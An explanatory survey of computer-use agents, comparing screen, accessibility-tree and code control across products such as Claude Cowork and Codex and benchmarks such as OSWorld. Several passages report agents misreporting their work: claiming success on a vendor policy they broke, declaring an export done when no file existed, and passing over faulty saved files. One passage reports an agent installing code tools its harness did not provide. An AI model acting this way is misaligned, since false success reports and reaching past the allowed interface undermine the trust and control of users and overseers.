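# General-purpose computer-use agents for knowledge work beyond programming

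## What computer-use agents are and how they act on a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by observing and acting on a computer over many steps. For example, if a person asks it to turn a folder of receipts into an expense report, the agent opens the receipts, reads the amounts, writes a spreadsheet and checks the totals. A chatbot that only explains how to make the report is not a computer-use agent. Several of the best-known agents started as tools for programmers, and their makers now offer them for other knowledge work. Knowledge work is work that produces information, such as analysis, documents, decisions and correspondence.

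### The loop

Every computer-use agent runs in a loop. A language model receives the person's instruction and an observation of the computer, which may be a screenshot, the contents of a file or the output of a command. The model then generates a request for an action, such as a mouse click. Software carries out the action, and the result becomes the next observation.

Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the loop in the standard notation for intelligent agents. At time t the computer is in a state s_t, which takes in everything on it, including programs running out of sight. The agent receives an observation o_t, which is only a partial view of that state. Given the observation and the instruction i, it draws an action a_t from its policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions:

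a_t ~ π(· | o_t, i)

A policy this simple has no memory, which most office tasks require. For example, an agent that reads a figure in one window must still have it when it moves to the next. Working systems therefore also give the policy earlier observations and actions. The loop ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached a step limit.

The partial view causes a good deal of trouble in practice. A screenshot of the front window doesn't show the rows below its lower edge. Sager and colleagues found that agents commonly look at the screen only after their own actions, as if nothing else could change it, so they don't notice an email that arrives in the meantime until after their next action.

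### Model, harness and interface

*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model operating through a harness. The model generates responses and requests. The harness is the software around it, which calls the model, executes its requests, enforces budgets and permissions, and prepares the context, meaning the text and images that the model receives at each step. People often say "the model" did a task when they mean the whole agent.

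They define an interface as a connection between the agent and one or more parts of the computer, with a language for requests and a language for observations. A graphical interface accepts clicks and keystrokes and returns screenshots. A shell, the text window where programmers type commands, returns text, including error messages. At each step, the agent therefore chooses both an interface and a request to make through it.

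A small spreadsheet helper illustrates the difference between a harness and an interface. The harness runs the helper under a time limit and decides whether it may access the file. The helper is the interface, and it determines which operations are available, such as reading or writing certain cells, and what they return. When an agent fails at a task, the model may have misjudged the data, the harness may have dropped an important page from the context, or the interface may have lacked an operation the task needed. A product name doesn't always identify these parts. OpenAI's agent Codex, for example, lets users choose among several models, so a result for "Codex" means little unless the model is also known.

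### The channels of control

Screen control, also called GUI control, is the channel with the widest reach, because almost every application has a graphical interface. It is also demanding for the model, which must turn a plan such as "click the submit button" into a click at particular screen coordinates, a step researchers call grounding. Developers often shrink the screenshots to save computation, which loses some detail. A screenshot also shows only what is on the screen. *Appshots*, OpenAI's guide to a feature that passes the contents of an open window to Codex, warns that the agent may receive only the visible part of a Google Docs or Google Sheets document. A direct connection to the service can supply the rest.

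An agent can also read an application's accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and values that the application exposes for screen readers and other assistive software. The agent can then find a button by its label and press it without working out where it is on the screen. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a hands-on review from April 2026, Codex on the Mac works mainly from this tree and falls back on screenshots and on AppleScript, Apple's language for scripting applications. The reviewer says few had done this before because the tree returns a lot of text and the wanted item can be twenty levels deep.

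Sager and colleagues are wary of structured descriptions. The Windows counterpart of the tree is often incomplete, because Windows programs are built with many different toolkits and some are very old. They suspect that agents trained on labels become brittle where labels are missing, and they recommend relying on the image instead, because visual conventions are much the same everywhere. The MacStories reviewer, by contrast, found Codex more precise than rivals that work from screenshots, but that was one person's day of testing on a Mac, so it doesn't address the problem on Windows.

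An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that a software maker publishes for other programs to use, such as "return the messages in this channel since Monday". It lets an agent work with a program without using its window. A connector makes an API available to an agent. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard by which a program lists the operations it offers and a harness calls them. MCP specifies how the harness and the program communicate, but the operations don't have to rely on an API. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supplies screen control in its programming agent Claude Code as an MCP server that the user switches on.

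Connectors are quick and exact, but they can only handle the requests they support, which can change with updates. Claude's connector for Microsoft 365, for example, could only search and read until July 2026. An update on 7 July, listed in Anthropic's *Release notes*, let it send email, change calendar events and create files. Its access to the messaging program Teams remained read-only, so Claude needed another way to post there.

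The last channel is code. The agent writes and runs a program or shell command, which can perform operations that no one planned for in advance. Code can read and write files, call APIs and control some applications directly. Code and API calls together make up programmatic control.

Anthropic and OpenAI rank these channels in much the same order. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, Claude tries a connector first, then a web browser, and uses the screen only when neither will do. Fetching messages through the Slack connector takes seconds, while clicking through the Slack window takes much longer and goes wrong more often. OpenAI's *Computer Use* likewise advises users to prefer a plugin or an MCP server for data and repeatable operations, and to reserve screen control for tasks where the agent has to see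 the screen. These are the companies' own judgments about their products, and neither guide supports them with measurements.

### One task through two interfaces

Suppose a workbook lists 300 orders, and 40 of them have a blank cell in the "Region" column. A second sheet gives each customer's region. The instruction is "Fill in the missing regions from the Customers sheet."

When the agent works through the screen, it starts with a screenshot that shows perhaps thirty rows. It spots a blank in row 12 and reads the customer's name. It clicks the tab of the second sheet, finds the name, reads "North", clicks back, clicks the blank cell, types the word and presses Enter. Then it looks at the screen again to check that "North" landed in row 12 and not in row 13. Filling every blank this way, with scrolling in between, takes well over a hundred actions. A capable model would find a shortcut, such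 as using the keyboard to enter a lookup formula, which is a small program, in one cell and then copying it to the others.

With a script, the agent first prints the column names and a few rows to learn how the workbook is laid out. It then writes a short program that loads the customer list, fills in the empty region cells across all 300 orders, saves the file, and prints how many cells it filled and which customers it couldn't match. Suppose the program fills 38 cells and can't match two customers. The agent looks those two up, finds that one sheet has "Brown & Co" where the other has "Brown and Co", and corrects the match. The whole job takes four or five requests.

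An agent working through the screen tends to make errors one cell at a time, and a person watching might catch them. A script repeats a wrong assumption in every row where it applies. For example, if some of the "blank" cells actually contain a space, the script skips them all and still reports success. It also works on the saved file, so it misses anything the user has typed since last saving. Agashe and colleagues, who also use spreadsheet editing as their example, point out that an agent can reach the same goal through two interfaces that require different decisions and give different feedback.

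The person gave the same English instruction in both cases. The agent acted through clicks in one and code in the other, and the user need not know which. The claim that plain language can control a computer, which concerns how the user gives instructions, is therefore separate from the claim that code can, which concerns how the agent acts. A model may understand a request perfectly but have no interface that can carry it out, or have full access through code but misread what the person meant by "missing". Instructions can also be spoken, as in ChatGPT's voice mode, though on the web and on phones the user must still approve an action with the on-screen controls, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

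### Skills and connectors

A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. For example, it might specify which template a firm uses for its monthly report and the order in which to check the figures. A connector gives an agent new operations, whereas a skill mostly tells it how to use the operations it already has. Agashe and colleagues argue that a skill composed of existing operations can combine them in new ways but cannot add to what the interface allows. In their system, Agent S4, one agent studies another agent's attempts and writes new interfaces for that agent to use.

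Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December so the same skill could work on other companies' platforms. A Cowork plugin now bundles skills and connectors with sub-agents, which handle parts of a task.

### From scripted robots to office agents

Office automation is much older than language models. In robotic process automation, scripted software robots carry out a workflow that someone has defined in advance, but they cannot handle requests that nobody scripted. Researchers meanwhile worked on agents that take instructions in ordinary language, at first mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. After ChatGPT appeared, most of that work moved to large language models. Sager and colleagues count systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind presented in 2024 among the first commercial prototypes.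 Only ten of the 87 agents in their survey, whose literature search ended with 2024, operated desktop machines. Most of the others worked on web pages or Android phones.

The products that now dominate office use grew out of programming tools. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex gave programmers agents that could edit files and run commands. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, described Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because someone who knows what to ask can do almost any computer task by having it run commands. According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, developers first used Claude Code for programming and soon used it for nearly everything else, which led the company to build a version without the terminal.

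Anthropic released that version, Claude Cowork, on 12 January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on its Max plan. It ran on the user's Mac in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. OpenAI released a Codex desktop app for the Mac in February and for Windows in March. In *Introducing the Codex app*, OpenAI described Codex as an agent that "uses code to get work done on your computer". Both products gained screen control later, Cowork on 23 March and Codex on the Mac in April.

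In July both companies moved beyond the desktop. Until then, Cowork users had to keep the app open while it worked, according to *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (Dotson, 2026). Since March some subscribers could direct it from a phone, but the work still ran on their own computer. From 7 July Cowork could run on Anthropic's servers and continue after the user closed the laptop. Two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an office agent built on Codex technology, and merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app. By then more than a million people were using Codex for something other than software, according to *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026). In September Anthropic began making Cowork's abilities available in every ordinary conversation with Claude.

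### What the current products can reach

The table gives the position in late 2026, except that the details of Codex's screen control date from June.

| Product | Where it runs | Files on the user's machine | Desktop applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's servers | Folders the user has connected, while the desktop app is open | Through the screen, with permission for each app; individual plans only |
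| ChatGPT Work on web or phone | OpenAI's cloud | No direct access | No direct access |
| ChatGPT Work in the desktop app | The user's computer or OpenAI's cloud | Files and folders the user opens to it | With the user's permission |
| Codex | The user's computer or OpenAI's cloud | Local folders and code repositories | On the Mac, apps the user allows |

Cowork runs its code on Anthropic's servers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Claude can still work with files on the user's computer, which it fetches through the desktop app when a task needs them. The sandbox protects that computer from faulty code, but Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* points out that the sandbox doesn't limit the access the user has granted.

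Screen control provides weaker isolation. Anthropic states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the applications it operates, and that an action in one application can affect another. For example, clicking a link in an email may open Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Claude is blocked by default from using some applications, including trading and cryptocurrency platforms.

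OpenAI sets different limits for Codex, which cannot operate terminal programs or itself through the screen because either would let it get around its own security rules. OpenAI says Codex also cannot log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security prompts. Since May 2026, users have been able to send Codex a task from a phone and have it work in permitted apps on a Mac that is locked with its screen off, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026).

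## The argument that code can control any software

People now use programming agents such as Claude Code to prepare tax returns and organise their notes. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, offer an explanation: knowledge work takes place entirely in software, so an agent that operates software through code can reach all of it.

1. People do knowledge work in software: documents, spreadsheets, databases, browsers and business applications.
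2. Programs can read and change the state of that software.
3. Language models write programs well and repair them when they fail.
4. So an agent that writes and runs code can do knowledge work in general.

A "general" agent could be one that can write a program to access the data and functions of any software, or one that can complete any task people do with that software. The second requires more, because an agent with access to a company's accounts doesn't necessarily know which invoices to dispute. The argument's premises are mostly about access. Showing that the agent can complete the work also requires assuming that it knows what the right result is and can tell whether it has produced it.

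Ivanov and colleagues list four things a general business agent must do: understand the request and the policies behind it, inspect the system by running code, decide what should happen in business terms, and write that decision back into the software. Programming skill helps mainly with inspecting the system and writing the decision back. An agent with perfect access to every file would find a travel policy just as hard to understand.

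The claim about reach also has a trivial version, that a coding agent can operate anything a person can by scripting mouse movements and key presses. This approach has all the difficulties of screen control. The version worth debating is that programs can access the software's state directly, without going through its windows.

### Code as a way of acting

Early language-model agents mostly acted by generating a short piece of structured text, often in the JSON format, that named one tool and its inputs. The harness ran the tool and returned the result, and the model then generated the next request. Some researchers had models write code to control robots and game characters instead, but those systems relied on hand-made commands and struggled to adjust to what happened after the code ran.

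*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a method in which the model writes Python for every action, runs it, and reads the output before writing more. Suppose an agent has to find which of 40 customers owe more than $5,000. With forms, it requests and reads one balance at a time, then draws up the list after forty rounds. With code, it writes a loop that fetches all the balances, compares each with 5,000 and prints the names. The balances stay in the program's variables, so the model doesn't have to copy them and can't mistype them. If the program uses a field that doesn't exist, Python stops and reports the line number, and the model can correct the error. The agent can also add a check that the balances sum to the total in the ledger. Next month somebody can run the same script on new figures, and it will apply the same rule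 to every customer.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built around code, describes these advantages more abstractly. Code is executable, so the harness can test what the model intended. It is inspectable, so a failure leaves a trace that the harness can return to the model. It is also stateful, so earlier work persists from one step to the next. An earlier survey, *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024), made the simpler point that code expresses detailed commands better than ordinary language does.

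Wang and colleagues tested CodeAct on 17 models. When a task needed only one tool call, most models did about as well with code as with JSON or plain text, or somewhat better. The differences were larger on 82 tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning, which typically needed several tools in combination. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best of them, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, against 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer turns per task. Some weaker models did worse with code, such as Claude Instant, which solved 20.7% of the tasks with code and 31.7% with JSON.

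The experimenters gave every model its tools as ready-made functions. Their result therefore shows that code is a good way to combine operations the agent already has, but not whether code can control software that offers no such functions.

Later work confirmed the advantage but found it to be narrower. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares code with JSON on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. All five Anthropic models and the three newest GPT generations did at least as well with code, while three older GPT models did not. On tasks that required a sequence of calls, code had no advantage when the sequence was short but led by 18.8 percentage points when it had twelve or more calls. With JSON, the model must generate a new response for every call, and each response can introduce an error.

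*RubricRefine* (2026) calls the method "code mode" and notes that open-source agent frameworks and production documentation treat it as a standard pattern. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) goes further and describes code as a "universal medium" for agents that work across many tasks and environments.

### Sixty clicks or one script

A small calculation shows why people expect code to be more reliable on long jobs. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a job takes 60 actions on the screen, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all sixty go right is

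0.99^60 ≈ 0.55

so an agent that almost never misses a click still spoils the job nearly half the time. To finish nine jobs in ten without a mistake, it would have to get each action right about 99.8% of the time. Now suppose that one script can replace all sixty actions. A script is harder to write than a click is to make, but the agent comes out ahead if its script is correct more than 55% of the time.

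Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) make the same argument without the numbers in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*. They say that errors compound over the many steps that screen control needs, while one API call can create a calendar event. The failures that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined in *GUI vs. CLI* are consistent with this argument. In 61% of 80 failed screen-control runs, the agent's main fault was doing things in the wrong order, missing a confirmation or stopping too soon. In the rest, it failed to find the right control.

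The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that no error is ever corrected. If the agent notices and repairs four errors in five, its effective reliability per action rises to 99.8%, and the whole job succeeds about 89% of the time. Some agents have a component for this purpose. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works only from screenshots, with a separate validator that checks the latest ones and sends the agent back to work if the result falls short. But an agent can't repair errors that go unnoticed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, an agent added three labels to a podcast recording, opened the dialog for exporting them and declared the job done, although the exported file didn't exist.

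The assumption that errors are independent is also a strong one. If each action is 99% reliable, the share of 60-action jobs completed without error can be anywhere from 40% to 99%, depending on how the errors are distributed. The share is 40% if no job contains more than one error, because the errors are then spread across 60% of jobs, and it rises to 99% if all the errors fall in 1% of jobs.

A faulty script tends to put many errors in one job. Suppose each of the sixty actions fills in one row of a table. The clicking agent, if it corrects none of its mistakes, leaves an average of 0.6 wrong rows per job and produces a perfect table 55% of the time. A script that is correct 95% of the time, and otherwise wrong in every row, produces more perfect tables but leaves an average of three wrong rows, five times as many. Which is better depends on who checks the table. A reviewer can spot a mistake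 that affects every row by looking at any one of them, but can easily miss a single wrong row in sixty during a spot check. The worst case for a reviewer is a script that goes wrong only in certain rows.

Saying that code replaces sixty actions with one also overstates its advantage. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands. Agents that used commands took an average of 10.7 steps per task, and agents that used the screen took 18.6. An agent still has to inspect its environment before it writes anything, and check the result afterwards.

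### Work and software that programs can't reach

Some knowledge work never enters software. A stock record may list 40 chairs when the warehouse holds 38, and a manager may have agreed to an exception over lunch. Fu and colleagues, who put code at the centre of agent design, acknowledge that perception, physical state and human intent are not code, although code can record parts of them and act on the record. This limits the argument but does not refute it, because much office work consists of acting on records.

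The premise that programs can read and change the state of software is harder to defend. Every application is a program that changes its own state, but an outside program can do so only if the application gives it access. An API covers only what its developer chose to include, and Zhang and colleagues point out that makers of phone apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their products. To compare screen control with commands, *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test tasks in desktop software, had to exclude the applications that nobody could sensibly operate from a terminal alone, which left 14 applications.

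An agent may have a method for controlling a piece of software but lack permission to use the account. Emergence AI's *Beyond the Browser*, a company blog post, names single sign-on and multi-factor login as a significant first hurdle for agents in large organisations. A program that calls an API usually needs a key, which an administrator may delay or refuse. Screen control still requires a login, but a person can complete it in the usual way. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced an agent that turned to the user when a website required login details or showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out.

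### The screen as the universal interface

OpenAI made a rival claim when it described that agent's screen, mouse and keyboard together as "a universal interface". Software for people must have an interface they can see and operate, so an agent that can see, point and type can use it without help from the software's maker. This matters most for the many minor applications that nobody will ever write a connector for. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) had already argued that the same clicks and keystrokes work across applications, while native APIs are often private. Andreux and colleagues add that the screen is sometimes the only option, because much of the software agents encounter has neither an API nor an MCP connection.

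*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) extends the claim to physical spaces. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote software that shows an agent a view of a room or a 3D scan, with buttons for moving around and selecting objects. One agent design, operating this software by mouse and keyboard, placed first, second, third and sixth in four research competitions in navigation and image analysis. When they gave the same model the same operations through an API, its scores were within four points of those with mouse and keyboard. They expect sufficiently capable agents to do equally well either way, though perhaps not equally fast.

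Taken literally, the two claims of universality include each other, because code can send clicks and an agent can type code into a terminal window. The practical disagreement is about which approach an agent should try first and how to handle an application that has a graphical interface but no API.

*CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) answers that a builder can add a command layer to the application, a set of text commands that run the code beneath its graphical interface. The builder finds the code that carries out the application's functions, matches the menu items to its operations, and writes a command for each. The builder also sets up a file that holds the project's state, which the agent can inspect and roll back. The original application still renders and exports the work, so the result is the same as a person would have got.

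Their main argument starts from an oddity in how researchers test agents. A test might require an agent to build a diagram by dragging shapes around a screen, even though a program then checks the result by opening the file and counting the shapes. Yang and colleagues argue that if a program can check the file, a program can often build it too. This is not always true, because being able to confirm that a presentation has ten slides with a title on each doesn't help a program write a persuasive one.

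The paper describes two cases at length. Blender, a 3D graphics application, already has a scripting API that exposes nearly everything its windows do. The paper's layer for Blender has 53 public commands, which it translates into a Blender script. The card game *Slay the Spire II* had no such API, and the useful information existed only inside the running game. The researchers therefore wrote a modification that runs inside the game, reads the player's cards and the enemies, and offers 24 actions, such as playing a card. For some actions, it still has to press the game's own buttons. Code can therefore control a program that lacks an API, but this took skilled work on one particular program, and few employers would let an agent's developer inject code into software such as a payroll system.

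Yang and colleagues' catalogue lists 83 command tools, 65 in its own collection and 18 from third parties. That shows the method applies widely, but not how much of each application the commands cover, and the paper reports recorded demonstrations and usage figures rather than success rates. Zhou and colleagues measured coverage on 440 tasks in 18 applications that have such tools, and found that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the tasks' checkers tested. When they had Codex write the missing commands, the success rate rose well above that of the best screen-control agent. But Codex relied on the checkers to identify what was missing, and an office has no equivalent.

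If the only goal is to operate as many applications as possible, controlling the screen is currently the better approach. Applications already have graphical interfaces, while someone has to build each command layer and keep it working as the application changes. This difference in effort should shrink as coding agents do more of the building.

### Defaults and appearances

Graphical interfaces also fill in details that users never have to think about. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add a sphere to a drawing in FreeCAD, a design application, and label it "Planet". When a person adds a sphere from the menu, FreeCAD gives the object the internal name "Sphere", and the person then changes only the label. The agent used commands instead and made "Planet" the internal name. The drawing contained a sphere, but every check on it failed because no object in the file had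 the internal name "Sphere".

A task in the audio editor Audacity went wrong in a similar way. The agent had to change the default sample format to 32-bit float, which a person picks from a list. The available commands didn't cover preferences, so the agent searched and chose a setting called "DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice". Audacity stores the preference under another name, as the number 524293. The rules of the experiment contributed to both failures, because they barred the agents from writing their own code to change the files. If it had suspected that its guess was wrong, an agent with more freedom could have changed the preference once in Audacity's window and checked which line of the settings file had changed.

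Code can handle more of the work that people judge by eye than one might expect. In one task, agents had to make a four-page diagram of a computer system. The screen-control agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished, while the agents using commands completed it, because a diagram file is largely a list of shapes, labels and connections. It is much harder to tell from that list whether the labels overlap or the page looks crowded. Yang and colleagues, who propose replacing clicking with commands, report related problems in their own tools. An application can exit normally but leave a blank file, and an effect in a project can vanish on export. They now check the exported file itself, and for some applications they render a preview for the agent or a person to look at. They also accept that some creative decisions still need rich visual judgment.

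### Rules that no program enforces

The easiest premise to defend is that models write and repair programs well. Ivanov and colleagues note that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to fix, rose from 49% to 78% during 2025. Each of those tasks comes with tests that show whether the repair works, whereas an instruction to order parts or approve expenses usually has no such tests.

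Ivanov and colleagues gave a coding agent the business software of a fictional company. One policy said to order only from American vendors. The agent understood the policy, and the vendor records had a field for country, but the agent's program ignored that field and accepted any vendor whose name contained a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The program ran through the whole vendor list without an error because the business software rejected badly formed requests but did not check where vendors were based. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its work was correct.

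Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on code encourages this. When a programmer's tests pass, the task is usually finished, so a model may learn to treat a run without errors as proof of success. They used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two 2025 models, and a newer model may well look up the country. It would still get no signal from the software if it broke some other policy, and Fu and colleagues list checking what a result means, as well as whether the code ran, among the field's open problems. The company could add a check that rejects any order from a vendor outside the United States, and the agent would then see an error and could repair its program. But a program can enforce a policy only if someone has stated it that exactly, and many office policies deliberately leave room for judgment.

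## Experiments comparing code, screen and combined control

Whether code works better than clicking depends on what counts as code in the experiment. Agents limited to ready-made commands have done worse than agents working through the screen, while agents that could write their own programs have usually done better. Several strong recent systems combine code with screen control. Nearly all the evidence comes from desktop tasks whose results a program can check.

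### OSWorld 1.0 and its shortcuts

Many of these experiments use OSWorld 1.0, a set of tasks that researchers at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. The agent gets a Linux virtual machine with mostly free applications, including the LibreOffice office suite, and an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. When the agent stops, a checker inspects the machine's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. There are 369 tasks, but most researchers leave out eight that need Google accounts. Half the tasks take six actions or fewer, and only about 12% take more than twenty.

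Scores on the benchmark have risen from below 10% to almost 70%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that audited it. College students scored 72% on the tasks in the original paper. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports 74.7% for xAI's Grok 4.7. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the benchmark's makers rewrote most of the instructions and checkers in July 2025 and have changed about a tenth of the instructions since. Repairing a broken task raises scores even if agents are no better. Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks.

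The audit also looked at how many tasks need the screen. One researcher went through every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They judged that about 15% of tasks require only a terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. In a further 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the screen use. In one of these, the agent must fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. It has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest. The two groups together make up about 160 of the 361 tasks.

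Agents do take these shortcuts. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness had no tool for running code. On the official leaderboard, agents with such a tool scored considerably higher than agents limited to the screen.

A high OSWorld 1.0 score is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses a mouse well. The leaderboard gap is also a poor measure of what code adds, because the agents differ in their models and harnesses too. The 15% and 30% figures are judgments about what scripts could do, and an agent may still write the wrong script.

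### Commands against clicks on matched tasks

In June 2026 Zhou and colleagues tried to remove those differences. They took tasks from OpenComputer, replaced the step-by-step instructions with descriptions of the result, and dropped tasks that made sense through only one interface. They also added tasks to balance the set, which had 440 tasks in 18 applications. For each task, every agent got the same instruction, starting files and checker. They measured full completion, the share of tasks in which every check passes.

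Screen agents could click, drag and type, but could not open a terminal or scripting console, even by clicking its icon. The other agents worked through CLI-Anything, which adds a command layer to an application. They could use the shell to read files and run the layer's commands, but could not change files with their own programs. If no command could complete a task, they had to declare it infeasible.

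Because the study bans free programming, it compares screen control with only one collection of commands. An ordinary coding agent that lacks a command can write one. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading the results as a limit on what unrestricted agents can do.

The best screen agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. Those are different models, and the stronger one had the lower score. Three models worked both ways, and for them the gap was far wider:

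- GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% through the screen and 24.3% with commands.
- Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% and 24.3%.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49.1% and 25.2%.

GPT-5.5 did twice as well with commands as any of these, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it with screen control, so the difference between its results with the two methods is unknown. It was also faster, averaging 188 seconds per task with commands, compared with 456 seconds for GPT-5.4 on the screen.

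The researchers read 80 failed command runs. In 75 of them, the main fault was in the commands, where an operation was missing or did something other than what its documentation described. One task was to relabel four parts in a FreeCAD drawing. The command tool tried to read the drawing as a file in the tool's own format and crashed, and the agent declared the task infeasible.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the screen agent made mistakes in carrying out sequences of steps because it didn't know the steps. On 176 tasks, they told it which menus and dialogs to use and in what order to act. GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but full completion rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task, which suggests that not knowing the steps was not the main cause of the mistakes.

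Full completion rose to 69.3% with the commands that Codex had repaired by consulting the checkers. Zhou and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound. Full completion varied a great deal by kind of work, as these rates show.

| Kind of work (number of tasks) | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (39) | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
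| Spreadsheets (36) | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Presentations (32) | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Notes and references (49) | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Video-call settings (20) | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Web browser (17) | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Diagrams and images (51) | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| 3D design (49) | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| All 12 kinds (440) | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Screen control did well in applications that show the user the steps of the job, such as browsers, while commands did well for files that are mostly lists of parts, such as diagrams and 3D designs.

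The spreadsheet row is surprising because spreadsheets are the standard example of work that suits code. The rules probably explain some of it, since they kept agents from writing the short script that a programmer would use. But GPT-5.5 completed only 15 of the 36 tasks even with repaired commands that could satisfy every condition the checkers tested. Evidently, an agent can have the right operations and still fail to pick and combine them correctly. The drop from 17 tasks to 15 after the repairs is small enough to be chance.

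### What changes when agents can write programs

Many applications come with a software development kit (SDK), a set of functions that programmers can call. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) had an agent write code using these kits for 368 tasks in eight applications, including LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and presentation programs. The agent solved 68.5% of the tasks this way, compared with 17.4% when it had to use commands generated with CLI-Anything. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures with CLI-Anything.

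The difference was large in office software. On spreadsheets, the agent solved 59.2% of tasks by writing code and 6.6% by using the commands. In FreeCAD, where Zhou and colleagues' agent had given up on the four labels, it solved 96.8% by writing code and 45.2% by using the commands. The 48.2% in the earlier study therefore mostly reflected an incomplete set of commands.

However, the difference between 68.5% and the screen agent's 59.1% does not show that code works better. Wu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which raises every score. They also used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and did not test a screen agent. An AI system wrote many of the tasks, and each of those entered the set only after that system had produced a correct result, which favours work that programs can do.

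Free programming was also inefficient, because agents spent much of their effort finding out which functions existed and how to call them. Wu and colleagues automatically built a more complete set of commands, with short descriptions grouped by the object each command acts on. With these commands, the agent used 73% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and solved 72.3% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues' screen agent might well have lost to an agent using commands of this quality.

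Some of the new commands only read the state of a file, so the agent can check what it has changed. When the researchers told the agent not to use them, its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. However, in 416 of the 581 runs where an agent reported that it had finished but the saved file was wrong, the agent had independently read the result back and missed the fault. This extends what Ivanov and colleagues saw in business software, where a program that ran without errors was mistaken for a correct one.

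### Three channels in one agent

Commercial products can use both code and the screen, and so can Hybrid Computer Use, a system that Wang and colleagues built at Microsoft Research. It attaches to an existing agent such as Codex or Claude Code, which keeps its own shell and file tools. The agent can also read and operate an application through its accessibility tree, or take screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. The model decides which of these three channels to use at each step.

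Mixing channels can cause errors of its own. Suppose an agent takes a screenshot to locate the "Save" button, then uses the accessibility tree to open a dialog that covers the button. A click at the old coordinates now lands on the dialog without raising an error.

The system guards against this with a check just before each action. When the agent tries to press a control through the accessibility tree, the system looks the control up again and checks that it is the one the model was shown. If the control has gone or been replaced, the system rejects the action rather than substituting a control with a similar name. Before a click at screen coordinates, it compares the position and stacking order of the windows with those in the last screenshot. If they differ, it returns a new screenshot instead of clicking. This second check compares only windows, so it would probably miss a list that had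 re-sorted inside one.

The agent can also send several actions through the accessibility channel in one request. For example, it can press "Export", wait for the dialog to open, type a file name, press Enter and wait for the dialog to close. The system stops at the first step that fails and reports what changed. It also shortens the accessibility tree, cutting the description of one window from 30,526 tokens to 1,237. This addresses the common complaint that accessibility trees return too much text.

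To measure what each part contributes, the researchers removed one part at a time and ran each version three times with GPT-5.4 on the 361 OSWorld 1.0 tasks. They also tested CUA Driver, an open-source interface with the same three channels. Scores here are averages that include partial credit.

| Version | Score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| All three channels | 65.59% | 28.6 |
| Without screen control | 66.08% | 32.2 |
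| Without the accessibility tree | 62.79% | 33.3 |
| Without the written skill | 64.00% | 33.5 |
| CUA Driver | 62.30% | 40.7 |

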